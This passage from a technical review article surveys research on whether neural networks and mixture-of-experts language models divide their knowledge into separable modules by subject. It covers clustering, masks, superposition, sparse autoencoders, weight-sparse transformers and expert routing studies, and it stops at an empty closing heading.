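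Other kinds of network gave mixed results. Most small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. Each of six large image classifiers was more clustered than nearly all of its shuffled versions, though sometimes by very little. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier report on this work, described the trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

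The experiments also suggest what produces the clusters. Networks that failed to learn random labels for random images were no more clustered than their shuffled versions. But when the training set was small enough to memorise, clusters appeared, even though random images have no subjects to divide up. Clusters also became clearer when the network could work out parts of a task in parallel, such as reading two side-by-side digits before adding them.

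In the test most relevant to knowledge nodes, Filan and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits, on pictures of vertical lines to be counted, and on a mixture of the two. If each kind of picture got its own region of the network, the mixture should produce more clustering than either kind alone. But the network trained on the mixture had an n-cut (lower means more clustered) of 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits. They warn that the line pictures were artificial and may not be representative. Still, the results give little reason to expect a separate cluster of weights for each subject.

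### Masks that isolate a job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for functional modules instead. They argue that modules should not be groups of neurons, because two jobs can use the same neuron through different weights. They train a network normally, freeze it, and then learn a mask that keeps or deletes each weight. They train the mask to maintain good performance on one chosen job, with a penalty for each weight it keeps, so the remaining weights are enough for that job.

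A learned mask might assemble a working subnetwork that the full network never used as a unit, so the researchers also tested the inverted mask, which keeps only the weights the first mask deleted. If the module is real and separate, the inverted network should fail at the chosen task but still do the others.

In one experiment, a network learned to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair had its own inputs and outputs. The table shows the accuracy of an ordinary feed-forward network in per cent. Guessing would score about 1%.

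| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 |
| Mask for a + b | 100 | 1 |
| Inverse of that mask | 20 | 94 |

The network had learned addition twice, in two largely separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues conclude that typical networks specialise their weights but fail to reuse a module when the same task comes up elsewhere. When a network used the same inputs and outputs for addition and multiplication, the masks for the two operations overlapped more in the first and last layers than in the middle. Sharing seemed to depend more on where data entered and left the network than on the operation it performed.

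Their image experiments came closer to finding modules for subjects. In networks that sort photographs into ten categories, some weights mattered for only one category. Deleting these weights sharply lowered accuracy on that category and barely affected the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. The rest of the network evidently still detected the blue, so the deleted weights were needed only to recognise features specific to aeroplanes.

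A module isolated with one set of examples can also be too narrow. Csordás and colleagues trained networks, including a transformer, to turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of moves. They then learned masks from restricted sets of examples, one of which left out every combination of a particular command with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the missing combinations, even though the same rules applied and the full networks could handle them. Chen and colleagues similarly found that knowledge neurons often work for one phrasing of a question and not another.

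### Groups of neurons in language models

The networks in these experiments were small, and most did not process language. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, studied two language models from Google. T5 is an ordinary transformer, while Switch Transformer is an MoE model, here with 16 experts per MoE layer. To compare the two, they divided the feed-forward neurons in each T5 layer into 16 groups of related neurons. This only labelled the neurons and did not change how T5 runs.

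They tested the neurons on 576 narrow abilities. Of these, 529 involved telling apart two senses of a word, 39 involved judging whether a statement of fact was true (one for each relation, such as a person's place of birth), and 8 were language tasks such as judging whether a review is positive. For each ability, they measured how well each neuron's activation predicted the right answer and marked the best 1 per cent of neurons in the layer. A group counted as functional if it contained far more marked neurons than expected by chance.

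The table shows the percentage of groups in T5 that passed this test for each kind of ability.

| Grouping of T5's neurons | Word senses | Facts | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.2 | 6.1 | 0.7 |
| By relatedness | 33.8 | 21.4 | 12.0 |

Even random groups often pass, because a neuron that is good at one ability is often good at similar ones, so a group can contain many marked neurons by chance. The evidence for modules is therefore the difference between the two rows, which is large for facts and tasks. Yet the groups are far from pure. For an average relation, about 2.7 per cent of the neurons in a functional group for facts were among the best for that relation, compared with 1 per cent of the whole layer.

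"Facts" is also a much broader category than a subject such as chemistry or geography, and the study did not look for separate groups for subjects like these. A group passes if its neurons help to judge statements across many relations, so it may respond to something general, such as whether two names plausibly belong together. Zhang and colleagues found neurons that were good at both facts and tasks, and they acknowledge that their categories overlap and may not suit a transformer.

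To see whether the groups mattered, they split T5's layers more finely, into 96 groups each, and added noise to the most relevant 10 per cent of groups in the last four layers, or about 3 per cent of all the groups. Average accuracy on language tasks fell by nearly 30 per cent, to about the level of guessing. Accuracy also fell on five tasks they had not used to choose the groups. These groups are therefore important, but damaging a separable module would have left the other tasks mostly intact.

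Researchers limited which experts Switch Transformer's router could choose in the last four layers, then trained the model further on seven tasks. The average score was 73.23 with all experts available, 74.45 with only the functional experts, and 72.78 with only the others. Keeping only the functional experts did not lower the score, which is encouraging for knowledge nodes. But removing them lowered it by less than half a point, so the remaining experts could perform nearly as well after the further training.

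Zhang and colleagues also found that the ranking of groups by ability had largely settled after about 15 per cent of the training steps, compared with about 75 per cent for individual neurons. In *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023) later used groupings of this kind to fine-tune ordinary language models as MoE models without adding parameters. Ordinary training thus seems to give transformers some functional structure, though these experiments don't show that the structure is divided by subject or that its parts can work alone.

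### Three features in two dimensions

The divisions could be so blurred because of superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes superposition as the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger, untangled one in which few connections are active.

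Suppose a very small network has two units, which can take positive or negative values, and has to represent three features: a chemical term, a New Jersey town and a Python command. It can place them 120 degrees apart:

- chemistry = (1, 0)
- New Jersey = (−0.5, 0.866)
- Python = (−0.5, −0.866)

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the current vector by the feature's direction, number by number, and adds up the products. It then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If only chemistry is active, the vector is (1, 0) and the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. After the ReLU they are 1, 0 and 0, so the network reads all three features perfectly from two numbers.

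Errors appear when two features are active together. Chemistry plus New Jersey gives the vector (0.5, 0.866), and the three readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so each active feature has half its proper strength. If all three features are active, the vectors cancel out and every reading is 0.

The accuracy lost by sharing therefore depends on how often features occur together. If each of three features is independently active in 1 per cent of inputs, about 1 per cent of the inputs with any active feature contain more than one. If each is active in half of inputs, 57 per cent do. When features are rare, fitting a third one into the same space reduces accuracy very little.

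This is a problem for the idea of knowledge nodes. An engineer would most like to separate subjects such as chemistry and New Jersey geography, because few questions need both. But for the same reason, a network can store them in the same neurons with little interference, and ordinary training doesn't discourage this.

The example also shows why a neuron is a poor unit of knowledge. If a researcher sets the first unit to zero, the chemistry reading drops from 1 to 0, while the readings for New Jersey and Python each drop from 1 to 0.75. Someone who tested only chemistry would call this unit "the chemistry neuron", although it also affects the other two readings.

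### Sparse autoencoders

If features are directions shared among neurons, researchers have to find the directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on a model's recorded activations. In its basic form, it turns an activation vector x into a much longer list f and then rebuilds x from that list:

f = ReLU(W₁x + b), x̂ = W₂f

Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector x̂. The second penalises active entries in the list, so the autoencoder has to describe each activation with only a few of them, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Each column of W₂ then becomes the direction of one candidate feature. In the example with three subjects, most of the recorded vectors would lie along one of three lines, and the shortest accurate description would use one entry for each line. According to Gao and colleagues,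 the list typically has millions of entries for real models.

Researchers then connect the features into circuits that show how a model reaches an answer. Gao and colleagues review the difficulties with this. One method needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of connections to explain a behaviour. Anthropic's circuit tracing (Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) works on commercial models and many kinds of behaviour, but it doesn't fully explain why attention heads attend where they do. The connections it finds across all inputs are also noisy, so researchers have to trace each prompt separately. These methods all replace parts of the model with simpler stand-ins, and the resulting circuit may reflect the stand-ins as well as the model.

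An autoencoder also doesn't turn a feature into a block of weights that an engineer could load or leave out, and running it alongside the model adds computation.

### Information that many parts of the model read

In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which traces recall with a different set of directions. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated the direction that most raises the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, averaged over many texts. They call this tool the Jacobian lens. At any point in a text, at most a few dozen of these directions are strongly active, and together they account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

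One test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, these swaps produced the matching answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the animal took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number, rather than that the "spider" direction simply contained some of the answer "8".

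A model can use the same direction to answer many questions. The researchers replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the answer for China each time. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 at twice the strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently.

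If many parts of a model read the same representation of "China", a geography module removed from the model would still need something to write "China" into the residual stream in a format the module can read. A shared core could do this, as in Apple's system, if it used the same format as the module. The researchers compare these shared representations to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the brain, in which specialised processors exchange information, but they add that language models have no obviously separable input processors of the kind the theory describes.

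Much of the model's work doesn't depend on these directions. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model was processing a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The researchers also list one-step factual recall among the tasks that don't need these directions. So recalling a single fact may be easier to separate from the rest of a model than answering a question that combines two facts, though the study did not try to separate either.

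### Taking the weights apart

One way to get from features to usable modules is to split the weights themselves. Gao and colleagues mention two methods from 2025, attribution-based and stochastic parameter decomposition, which rewrite a network's weights as a sum of simple components:

W = P₁ + P₂ + P₃ + …

The methods look for components such that only a few affect the output for any one input. This suits superposition better than sorting neurons into groups does, because several components can contribute to the same weight. If component P₁ handled chemistry and component P₂ handled New Jersey, an engineer could subtract P₂ without removing P₁, even though both used the same neurons.

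Researchers are still looking for an interpretable way to divide up the weights of large models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) treats the problem as unsolved for ordinary, dense models. Even with such a method, software would need to know which components a question required before it could skip the rest.

### Training with most weights at zero

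The other approach is to train a model that is less tangled from the start. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They kept fewer weights as training went on, until about one in a thousand was left in the sparsest models. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few places, so it is difficult to spread a concept over many neurons.

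They tested the models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, fixing every neuron or channel outside the circuit at its average activation. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

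The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. In the first feed-forward layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and the second's to copy its type to the end of the text.

When a list is inside another list, the model has to close two brackets instead of one. Gao and colleagues found that the model estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. They predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes, and it did, even in dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the researchers understood the mechanism.

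These circuits are the clearest separable modules in this line of research, but each does a very small job and none stores knowledge of a subject. They also aren't fully isolated. The main parts of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. In more complex tasks, concepts are still spread over several neurons that also do other things. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, far more than in dense models, but that one weight can play different roles in several circuits.

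Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. For a given model size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Making the models wider improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones.

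They also tried to explain a finished dense model by training a sparse one to match it, along with small "bridge" networks that translate activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect, and they call these results preliminary.

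Gao and colleagues suggest combining sparse weights with mixture-of-experts layers to reduce the compute needed. These layers skip weights in whole blocks, which hardware can do more efficiently than skipping zeros scattered through a matrix. The researchers expect that the combination could also reduce superposition, because the model doesn't use every parameter for every token.

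## What do the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in?

Ordinary training doesn't seem to divide a network by subject, but in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model, engineers divide each MoE layer into experts before training. If one expert stored knowledge of chemistry and another stored knowledge of law, experts would be the best existing candidates for knowledge nodes, because the software already runs only a few of them for each token.

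Some researchers report that experts favour subjects such as biology or programming, and others that experts respond to particular words and punctuation marks, whatever the text is about. Studies from 2026 report that an expert may also perform one narrow task, such as closing brackets, or handle several unrelated features. There is also evidence that a few general experts do much of the processing in every subject. The studies used different models and measured different things, so some of these accounts can be true at the same time.

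### Counting tokens by source

Early studies counted how often each expert processed text from different labelled sources. Jiang and colleagues (2024) found little variation between sources in Mixtral, the MoE model they developed at Mistral AI, and concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. Muennighoff and colleagues (2024) reported that texts from different fields activate markedly different experts in their open model, OLMoE. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) suspect that Mixtral is an exception because its developers made the experts out of an ordinary trained model.

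Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 32 experts per layer. They used about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile, a public collection of text that keeps code, scientific papers and legal documents apart. For each expert and each part, they computed

preference = (the part's share of the expert's tokens) / (the part's share of all tokens)

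If code makes up 10 per cent of the text and 20 per cent of what an expert processes, the expert's preference for code is 2. The preferences clustered around 1, although a few experts strongly preferred code or scientific papers. If each part of the Pile had its own experts, most preferences would have been close to 0 and a few would have been very high.

This is evidence against experts specialising in broad kinds of text, but the test is crude. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAE Interprets MoE* that the researcher chooses the categories, which may not match the model's own. The labels also apply to whole documents, while the router decides token by token. A mathematics problem may be mostly a story, for example, but the count would treat every word as mathematics. The count also shows only which experts ran, not how much each one changed the output.

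### The best of many experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, asked whether the neurons inside an expert are less polysemantic, meaning that each responds to fewer unrelated things, than those in an ordinary, or "dense", model. They tested 12 models on 58 concepts from parts of speech, code, natural-language text and LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics.

For each concept, the researchers collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise the concept from the activations of only 1 to 64 neurons. They measured the probe's success by its F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect probe. F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of the probe's positive answers that are right and the share of the real examples that it finds.

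In MoE models, a probe that used a single neuron often did nearly as well as one that used 64, while in dense models single neurons did much worse. OLMoE, with about one billion active parameters, also beat a dense model from the same family with seven times as many. Herbst and colleagues conclude that running only a few experts per token makes a model more likely to represent a concept with a single neuron.

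The method probably favours MoE models, though. The researchers trained probes on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of an MoE model, then reported the best result for each concept. That means picking the best of 48 results for a dense model with 48 layers, but the best of 6,144 for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 48 layers of 128 experts. If the scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 48 would be about 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 6,144 about 3.7.

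The same bias could also contribute to their finding that neurons are cleaner in models that run a smaller share of their experts. Mixtral runs a quarter of its experts for each token and scored noticeably lower than Qwen3, which runs a sixteenth. But Mixtral also has only 8 experts per layer to choose from, while Qwen3 has 128.

An expert's probe also uses only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, while a dense layer's probe uses all of them. Herbst and colleagues chose this design to measure what the expert itself represents, and they acknowledge that the router has already done some of the sorting. This makes the concept easier to detect, because the expert's neuron has to distinguish it only from the other tokens sent to that expert. Routing can also unbalance the sample. If 90 per cent of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a probe that labels every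 token as an example has an F1 score of 0.95.

The probes show that an MoE model usually has at least one expert in which a single neuron tracks a given concept. They provide little evidence about how cleanly neurons in a typical expert track single concepts, or whether an expert as a whole specialises in one subject.

### A one-sentence label for each expert

To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues looked for the texts in which each expert had the most effect. They measured effect by multiplying the router's weight by the length of the expert's output vector, because an expert can receive a token and add almost nothing. For each expert, they picked the 20 texts in which this product peaked highest and had a language model write one sentence about what the expert does.

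Many of the labels describe narrow tasks. One expert in OLMoE completes chemical and biological words that end in "-amine" or "-ase", and another closes brackets in LaTeX. An expert in ERNIE continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or". A few experts have labels that make them sound like small knowledge nodes, such as an OLMoE expert for legal and patent documents and a Qwen3 expert for the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are "fine-grained task experts" rather than broad subject specialists or simple token processors.

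They checked the labels by asking another language model to distinguish 10 texts in which the expert was active from 10 in which other experts were active. Most experts scored above 0.8, but Lasy and colleagues note that always answering "active" scores 0.67 on such a balanced set, so the result is weaker than it looks.

Lasy and colleagues then tested this labelling method under harder conditions. They sampled the positive examples from all the texts an expert processes, rather than from those with the strongest activity, and used 15 positive and 85 negative examples per expert. Always answering "active" would now score 0.26. The labels averaged 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE, and 19 per cent of OLMoE's experts scored exactly zero because their labels were too narrow. The marking was also stricter, so these scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, but the results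 suggest that a label based on an expert's 20 strongest activations covers only a small part of what it does. The "Iran expert", for example, may also do many other things.

Herbst and colleagues also tested 30 experts from OLMoE on new sentences written from the experts' labels. In "the elephant in the room", for example, the expert being tested should run at the second "the" and raise the score of "room". In most cases, the expert ranked among the top eight contributors to the target word. On sentences written for other experts, it did not run in 80 per cent of cases. That is not evidence of selectivity, because OLMoE runs 8 of its 64 experts for each token, so a router choosing at random would skip any given expert on 87.5 per cent of tokens. But experts ran much more often on the sentences written for them, so the labels do help predict when an expert will run.

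Finally, they compare broad and narrow specialisation directly. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far each expert's mix of clusters differed from the average for its layer. In late layers, the words that experts promote looked far more specialised with 5,000 clusters than with 10, which they take as evidence that experts do narrow tasks. However, this measure almost has to rise with the number of clusters, because merging "bees" and "bacteria" into "biology" can only preserve or reduce the measured difference between two experts. The comparison would be more convincing if they showed how much of the rise is automatic.

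### The same few experts in every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Illusion of Specialization* that mostly the same experts receive questions about law and about physics, which suggests that experts don't divide the work by subject. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on exam questions from the MMLU benchmark. They grouped its 57 subjects into nine fields, such as physics, humanities, and business and law, and recorded the average weight that the router gives each expert in each field.

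They then looked for experts that rank among the most used in more than 80 per cent of the fields, and kept those that best combined a high rank with a steady one. They call these experts a "standing committee", which has two to five members in the layers they describe in detail. The largest share of routing weight they report for a committee is 70.5 per cent, which goes to 4 of the 64 experts in layer 19 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The average member there receives about 36 times as much weight as the average non-member. In OLMoE the committee's share is 30 to 44 per cent.

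The committee receives words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" whatever the field. Chemical symbols and financial terms go to many experts, depending on the context. Wang, Xu and colleagues therefore propose a general core that handles reasoning and grammar, surrounded by experts that supply specialised knowledge. Knowledge of chemistry would still be spread across the outer experts.

The effect may be smaller than it appears, because the researchers by default read the router's weights only at the last token of each multiple-choice question. That token is probably part of a fixed format that is the same in law and in physics, so routing could be similar there but differ while the model reads the technical terms. The researchers supplement the exam questions with ordinary web text, but their main results rest on MMLU.

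A committee's membership also depends on how many experts the model runs for each token. OLMoE normally runs eight. When the researchers reduced this to six, the new committees kept only 39 per cent of the original members on average, and with four they kept 17 per cent. With 12 or 16, they kept fewer than 30 per cent.

To test whether the committee matters, they blocked its members in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, one layer at a time. The share of correct answers fell from 39 per cent to between 3 and 12 per cent in the layers they highlight, and the model often gave no answer at all. But they acknowledge that they didn't block an equal number of other experts for comparison. Removing experts that carry most of a layer's weight would probably do damage whatever their role. Still, the result suggests that loading only a subject's own experts may not be enough, because the model may also need the general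 ones.

### Why similar texts reach the same experts

*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* offers a mechanical explanation for these patterns. In most MoE models, the router multiplies the token's vector h by a matrix P, which gives one score per expert. For two tokens with vectors h₁ and h₂, the difference between their scores is P(h₁ − h₂), and its size obeys

‖Ph₁ − Ph₂‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖h₁ − h₂‖

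Here ‖P‖ is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. If the two vectors are nearly the same, their scores must be too, so the tokens will usually go to the same experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter version that counts only the directions in which real tokens vary most, and they confirm the pattern in five models.

Tokens with similar vectors use similar experts, but similar expert use doesn't imply similar vectors. A router gives the same scores to tokens whose vectors differ only in a part it doesn't use, and the researchers did find very different vectors with similar scores. In their abstract, they describe similar vectors as both necessary and sufficient for similar expert use, but their measurements support only "sufficient".

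Because the router chooses experts by vector similarity, counts of expert use by source sometimes seem to reveal subject experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick compared 100 web texts with 100 mathematical ones and found that texts from different collections tend to have less similar vectors, so they use different experts. The router doesn't need a category called "mathematics" to separate them. The token alone can't fully explain the choice of experts. In gpt-oss-20b, the word "apple" reached largely the same experts in the first layer in an everyday sentence and in a programming one, but the overlap shrank in later layers, where the vector contains more of the context.

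Within a subject, the choice of experts seems to depend as much on the author's way of writing as on which problem the text solves. The researchers took solutions that 60 models had written for 30 competition problems in mathematics and passed them through three MoE models. For each solution, they listed the experts that did 80 per cent of the processing. Solutions to the same problem by different models shared about 60 per cent of these experts, and solutions to different problems by the same model shared at least as large a percentage. All the texts were about mathematics, so this test can't show whether mathematics as a whole has its own experts.

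The experts in use can also change once the model starts to answer. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly identical experts to read a difficult exam question and to read a passage about the history of Wimbledon, but the overlap shrank as it wrote its answer to the question. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the fixed opening of gpt-oss's answers causes the resemblance, and they found no comparable effect in ERNIE. Still, their result is another reason for caution about committees identified at the last token of a question. A system that picked its knowledge nodes based on which experts run during the question could pick the wrong ones for the answer.

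### Unrelated features in one expert

Studies have not yet settled whether the topics and patterns that one expert handles are related or unrelated, two possibilities that Lasy and colleagues distinguish. Real text contains far more narrow topics and patterns, which they call "micro-domains", than a layer has experts, so some micro-domains have to share an expert. Their examples of micro-domains include anatomy, diseases and medical procedures.

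Under the domain specialisation hypothesis, similar micro-domains share an expert. For example, a medical expert would handle anatomy, diseases and procedures. Under the superposed specialisation hypothesis, an expert handles largely unrelated micro-domains. One observed expert responds to herbs and spices as well as to instructions for C and C++ compilers, and another responds to medical conditions and electronic components.

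The second arrangement has the same advantage as superposition. Recipes seldom contain C++ code, so one expert can handle both recipes and C++ without the two interfering. Anatomy and diseases often occur in the same text, so an expert responsible for both would have to keep them apart while both are active. A medical expert might therefore be harder to build than a mixed one.

To test the hypotheses, the researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in each model's activations. For each expert they did the following:

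1. They estimated how much each feature helps to push the expert's score above the level it needs for selection, and kept the 20 features with the largest effect. No feature could count for more than one expert.
2. A language model described each feature from the texts that activate it most.
3. Software sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters.
4. They counted how many clusters the expert's 20 features fell into.

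In their reading, an expert with a single subject would score 1, and an expert with 20 unrelated features would score 20. The average was 11.3 in layer 20 of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in layer 15 of OLMoE. If the features fell at random into 50 equally large clusters, the expected number would be

50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

so experts are tidier than chance, but much closer to a random mixture than to one subject.

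One cluster out of 50 is a narrow topic, and a broad medical expert could easily cover several. Dividing the 50 clusters equally among the 32 experts in a layer of gpt-oss-20b would give most experts more than one. Eleven clusters still seem too many for one subject, unless the clusters split subjects very finely. Real clusters also differ in size, so random features would fall into fewer than 16.6 of them, and the experts might be closer to chance than the figures suggest.

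If an expert does many things, a good description has to list them. Lasy and colleagues gave a language model examples for 45 features per expert and had it write a longer description. In their harder test, these descriptions scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, while labels based on an expert's strongest moments scored 0.38 and 0.31. Simple lists of the words that most often reach each expert scored 0.30 and 0.34. This supports the idea of mixed experts, but with a score of 0.49, the longer descriptions still leave much of the routing unexplained.

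Lasy and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reports that some experts specialise in particular languages. An expert may run often on Spanish text, yet Spanish may be only a small part of what it processes. Studies that pick a subject and look for the experts that run often on it can miss this, because they don't record what else those experts process.

### How load balancing spreads a subject out

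Part of the mixing may come from training. Without any correction, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, and the others learn little. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use, called a load-balancing loss. Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, give a common version for a layer with E experts:

L = E × Σ fᵢPᵢ, summed over the experts

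Here fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Suppose there are four experts and each token goes to one. If the load is even, every fᵢ and Pᵢ is 1/4 and the penalty is 1. If every token goes to the same expert with probability 1, the penalty is 4.

The effect of load balancing depends on which tokens the software counts together. If it balances the load within a single article about chemistry, sending the whole article to a chemistry expert incurs the maximum penalty, so the router has to spread the chemistry over all the experts. If it counts many articles on different subjects together, a chemistry expert can take the chemistry while other experts take the rest, and the load stays even.

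Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick describe how a router might learn to ignore a subject. Each token's vector can be written as μ + ξ, where μ is what all the tokens in the batch share and ξ is what distinguishes that token. The router's scores are Pμ + Pξ, where P is its weight matrix. If Pμ is (3, 0, 0, 0), the shared part alone gives the first of four experts a probability of about 87 per cent on every token. Balancing pushes Pμ towards equal numbers, such as (3, 3, 3, 3), which have no effect because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. If the batch is entirely about chemistry, μ includes the signs of chemistry, so the router learns to ignore them.

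Their proof applies to a simplified router, but they found signs of this suppression in gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used such a penalty. They didn't find it in two models that balance the load differently. Those models differ from gpt-oss in other ways, including the training algorithm for at least one, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Falke and colleagues at Amazon tested this in a controlled experiment. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Korean and Arabic. Each model had one MoE layer with 32 experts and ran four per token, so every language could have four experts of its own. For each expert, they found the language that supplied most of its tokens and recorded that language's share. They call the average of these shares "routing purity".

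When the researchers balanced the load within one text at a time, they could increase purity only by using the experts less evenly, and vice versa. Balancing over more texts, up to 64, allowed both higher purity and more even use, and the model's predictions also improved. The choice between four balancing methods mattered much less. The researchers report that the finding also holds for a model 35 times as large.

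In practice, much of the public training software balances expert use over only the text on one processor, which is often a single sequence. *Demons in the Detail*, a 2025 study by Zihan Qiu and others, had already pointed out this problem. According to Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, it found that balancing over such small batches left experts with the same pattern of use for every topic.

Lasy and colleagues also name load balancing as a likely reason that experts handle a mix of subjects, though it may not explain their own results. OLMoE's training batches contain four million tokens, enough to cover a wide range of subjects, and OpenAI hasn't published the batch size for gpt-oss. A large batch helps experts specialise only if the software balances the load across the whole batch. Nobody has yet shown how mixed OLMoE's experts would be if the load were balanced over more or fewer tokens.

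Falke and colleagues also tried assigning tokens to experts by language instead of letting the router learn. Doing this for all tokens gave worse predictions than any learned router. They got the best result by fixing the assignment for only about half of the tokens, those that a classifier could most confidently match to a language. The other half included digits, punctuation and names, which occur in every language. Subjects overlap more than languages with different scripts, so dividing tokens by subject would probably leave even more of them without a clear match.

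### Selection and contribution

Most of these studies measure which experts the router selects, but a selected expert may contribute little. Zhuo and colleagues, at the Chinese company ByteDance and Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, measured what each expert contributes. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, with about a million features for each layer.

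The layer's output is a weighted sum of the outputs of the eight selected experts. An active feature's strength is a weighted sum of the numbers in that output, plus a constant. The researchers can therefore split the strength exactly into one part per expert:

strength of feature i = Σ gⱼ(wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ, summed over the selected experts j

Here gⱼ is the router's weight for expert j, uⱼ is the expert's output, and wᵢ and bᵢ belong to the feature. Suppose the router gives expert A a weight of 0.3 and expert B a weight of 0.1. If A's output matches the feature with a strength of 1 and B's with a strength of 9, A contributes 0.3 and B contributes 0.9. B supplies three-quarters of the feature, although its router weight is a third of A's.

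Contributions were much more concentrated than the router's weights. In layer 30, the expert with the highest weight received 23 per cent of the total on average, while the expert that contributed most to a feature supplied 51 per cent of the positive contributions. Averaged over 1.5 billion tokens, 62.1 per cent of the features in this layer had exactly one dominant expert, compared with 57.4 per cent in layer 4 and 56.7 per cent in layer 46. An expert counts as dominant if its average share is at least 20 per cent. This is a modest standard, but an equal share among 128 experts would be under 1 per cent.

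Zhuo and colleagues then had a language model describe up to 2,000 of each expert's dominant features in layer 30. The table shows, for four experts they single out, the share of descriptions that fit the expert's main theme.

| Expert | Theme | Share of its features (%) | Share of other experts' features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7 | 1.9 |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6 | 3.5 |
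| 1 | Geometry | 78.1 | 2.0 |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1 | 6.7 |

These experts are the closest things to knowledge nodes that anyone has reported in a standard MoE model. The layer has experts for recognisable branches of code and mathematics, but no single expert for all of either subject. Researchers who compare all code with all other text would miss this specialisation.

Other experts in the same layer have themes that don't belong together. Their labels include "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", "Python competitive programming and Star Wars", and "Christian theology and role-playing game mechanics". The labels may understate the mixing, because the researchers limited each label to nine words and told the language model to drop the lesser themes if they didn't fit. Of the 128 experts, 36 belong to groups that aren't subjects, such as punctuation, grammatical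 constructions and personal names.

The study covers one model. The study's autoencoder was least accurate in the layer with the labels, where it missed 25 per cent of the variation in the output. The missing part could be tidier or messier than the rest.

### How far the findings agree

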